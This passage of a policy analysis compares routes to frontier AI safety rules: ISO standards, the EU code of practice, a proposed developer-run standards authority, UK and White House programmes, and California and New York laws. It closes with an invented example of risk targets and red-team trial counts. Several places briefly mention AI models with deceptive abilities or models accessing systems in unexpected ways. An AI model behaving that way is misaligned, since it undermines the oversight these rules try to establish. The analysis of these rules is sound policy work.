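Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard would give them a presumption of conformity. Article 40 of the EU AI Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, provides for the Commission to request standards on general-purpose models "as applicable".

The Commission doesn't appear to have requested a standard. In MLex's report on the delay, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. That date is plausible, because if the Commission made a request in early 2027 and the work again took 38 months, the standard would arrive in the spring of 2030.

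Enforcement has begun without a standard. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model providers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Comparing the code with ISO/IEC 42001 is an imperfect test of how consensus affects requirements, because a law required the code's drafters to address systemic risk and no such law applied to ISO/IEC 42001. That mandate may explain as much of the difference between the two documents as the lack of a consensus vote on the code. Asking JTC 21 to turn the code into a standard would be a much better test, because the law and the dangers would be the same but the procedure would be different. Researchers could then compare the two texts line by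 line to see which requirements the standard kept.

### A standards authority run by the developers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary.

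His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. It has this power because firms that deal with the public generally have to join. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reviews its rules and hears appeals.

The Trump administration considered a similar plan that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, with no government oversight. Stan (2026),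 in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's tentative name and writes that it would reportedly set standards for pre-release tests and safety incident reports, and certify outside auditors. The companies haven't explained how the body would enforce its rules.

The plan copies FINRA's funding model but, without SEC backing and compulsory membership, lacks most of FINRA's power. A developer that disliked the authority's verdict on a model could apparently leave. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, had every operator as a member and still needed the government regulator to shut down the Peach Bottom plant.

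The voting model can be used to estimate roughly how strict such a body might be. If any one of three founders can block a requirement, and their estimates of the risk vary as widely as before, the most expensive requirement that can pass typically costs about $0.15 million a year. That's slightly below the $0.21 million for an International Standard and far below the median member's $1 million. The founders may well think the risk is higher than others do, since the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind all supported a slowdown in September. If all their estimates were ten times higher, the limit would rise to $1.5 million.

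Critics have focused on who would be in charge. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with them, but the worry has a basis, because a fixed testing cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Tests that cost $10 million per model would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 10 per cent for one that earns $100 million. In *Financial Crises Teach Us…* (2026), Steele draws on financial history to argue that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

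The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to companies paying for their own credit ratings, a practice that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the process that defines "safe" and "tested". Its three authors include former AI advisers at the National Security Agency and NIST.

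Adding the government back would raise a legal question. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling one broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not make the final decision about who can stay in business. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper on whether an AI version would be constitutional. An advisory authority would avoid the problem, but it couldn't stop a release.

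### Government programmes and state laws

The UK government has a softer approach. On 12 October 2026 its AI Security Institute announced a programme to develop best practice with companies and other governments. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that dangers now emerge while companies are still developing a model, earlier than several existing practices assume. The programme's results could later inform formal standards, but the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements.

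That could give a standards committee a tested method to write down, which is what it most lacks. The institute has three years of experience with unreleased models and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in them. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Its access has also been under threat, and a company that expected an awkward result to become a standard might stop cooperating.

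Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Each must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

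The White House says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This addresses the right danger for an agent that might disable a power grid, but "unexpected" is as subjective as "sufficiently strong", and each company may end up deciding for itself what counts as unexpected. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

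Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer. Consensus bodies can help by setting requirements for auditors, as ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) does for organisations that certify AI management systems. A similar standard for people who test frontier models could specify their qualifications and independence without anyone having to agree on the probability of a catastrophe.

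State laws go further because developers must obey them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons or loss of control. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes new proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and for independent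 monitors inside AI companies.

California's legislature defined catastrophe numerically but left each developer to choose the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The law also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A strict ISO standard could therefore gain influence without a new law, but for now a developer can cite ISO/IEC 42001.

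### How the routes compare

| Route | Time | Who can stop it | Catastrophes it names | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | Normally up to 36 months | Just over a quarter of the national votes | None in ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a company follows its process |
| EU code of practice | 9 months | The Commission; companies can decline to sign | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Model reports, and tests by the AI Office |
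| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Launch planned within months | Probably its founders | Cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, in the original proposal | Not yet decided |
| UK best-practice programme | No end date | No one, but companies can withhold access | Emerging risks during development | Depends on access to models |
| White House accord | 4 months to minimum internal standards | Any company, for itself | Unexpected access to systems | An outside auditor, with no completion date |
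| California's SB 53 | About 9 months | Legislators or the governor | Weapons, loss of control and some crimes by AI, above a set level of harm | Published frameworks and incident reports |

Rules written outside consensus bodies are produced faster and are mostly more specific about severe harm, which counts against the claim that the subject is too immature for any rule. Not needing a consensus vote helped rule-writers name the dangers and require testing. It hasn't given them a measure of risk, though, and none of the rules sets a common limit on the probability of a catastrophe or a common threshold for a dangerous ability.

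Another reason for the speed is that these rules leave some decisions to the companies. The accord could set early deadlines because each company writes its own controls, and the EU code could appear in nine months because providers choose their own tiers. A committee that had to agree on one set of controls for six companies would need longer, but if it succeeded, an auditor could compare the companies against the same controls.

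Consensus bodies have a clearer advantage in international reach. China votes in ISO and IEC but has no part in drafting American accords or EU codes. It is also absent from the network of government AI institutes, whose ten members completed their first guidance on evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The EU code and the state laws reach foreign developers that want to do business there, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance worldwide. But a developer that stays out of those markets can ignore these rules.

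An elected legislature has the most legitimacy to decide how much risk its own public should bear, but little to decide for people in other countries. The Council on Foreign Relations piece predicts that European and Asian allies will hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. ISO's system of national votes was designed to address that problem, although companies can still dominate the national committees that decide the votes.

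### Governments set the target, committees write the tests

Under one proposal, a government would decide how much risk is tolerable, and a consensus body would write the methods for showing that a developer has stayed within that limit, as regulators and SAE committees do in aviation. The consensus body could no longer loosen the limit to win votes, and the government wouldn't need to know how to design every test.

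ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for American federal law, gives the regulator an even larger role. The regulator would set minimum safety standards using industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and states could still pass stricter laws. The standards could never fall below a level already set. This would protect them after public alarm fades, but the regulator would need some way to replace a test that turns out to be useless.

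The main objection is that nobody knows how to measure what the rules target. A Council on Foreign Relations publication describes frontier assessment as having no settled science. Models reach the top score on existing tests, results are reported without their uncertainty, and a certificate can go out of date when the model changes.

To see how this would affect a committee, suppose a government limits the chance that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack to 1 in 1,000 a year. That chance is roughly the number of serious attempts a year, times the share that get past the safeguards, times the chance that the model's help turns a failed plot into a successful one. In this invented case, experts think there might be anywhere from 1 to 100 attempts a year, and they put the chance that the help makes a plot succeed at anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

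With the highest figures, the safeguards can fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 attempts, which would take about 30,000 trials without a failure to show. With the lowest, the model meets the target without safeguards. The committee would have to choose between these figures before it could write a test, which would restart the argument about acceptable risk within the committee.

Aviation's target also rests on a guessed number, but engineers there can use the failure rates of parts to calculate whether a design meets it. For AI, the government would have to set a target closer to what can be tested. As with earthquakes, it could allow at most a 10 per cent chance of failure, in this case against a specified team of attackers, and the committee would then write the test method.

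Even then, details that seem technical could change the target. Suppose that each hour of work gives the team an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A team with 100 hours succeeds 9.5 per cent of the time, so the model passes. With 700 hours, the team succeeds about half the time, and the model fails badly. The number of hours therefore determines whether the company can release the model, so the government has to set the hours as well as the percentage. The committee would still decide how to recruit the team, record its attempts, judge success and make two laboratories' results comparable, because consensus suits that work better.

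Governments may also decline to set any target. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes", and his administration couldn't agree on its own draft order. If other governments choose different targets, a shared test would still be useful, because one country could require a failure rate below 5 per cent and another below 10 per cent using the same trials. ISO and IEC can start on the method before any government sets a target, and their work on red teaming, in the ISO/IEC 42119 series, could become part of that method.
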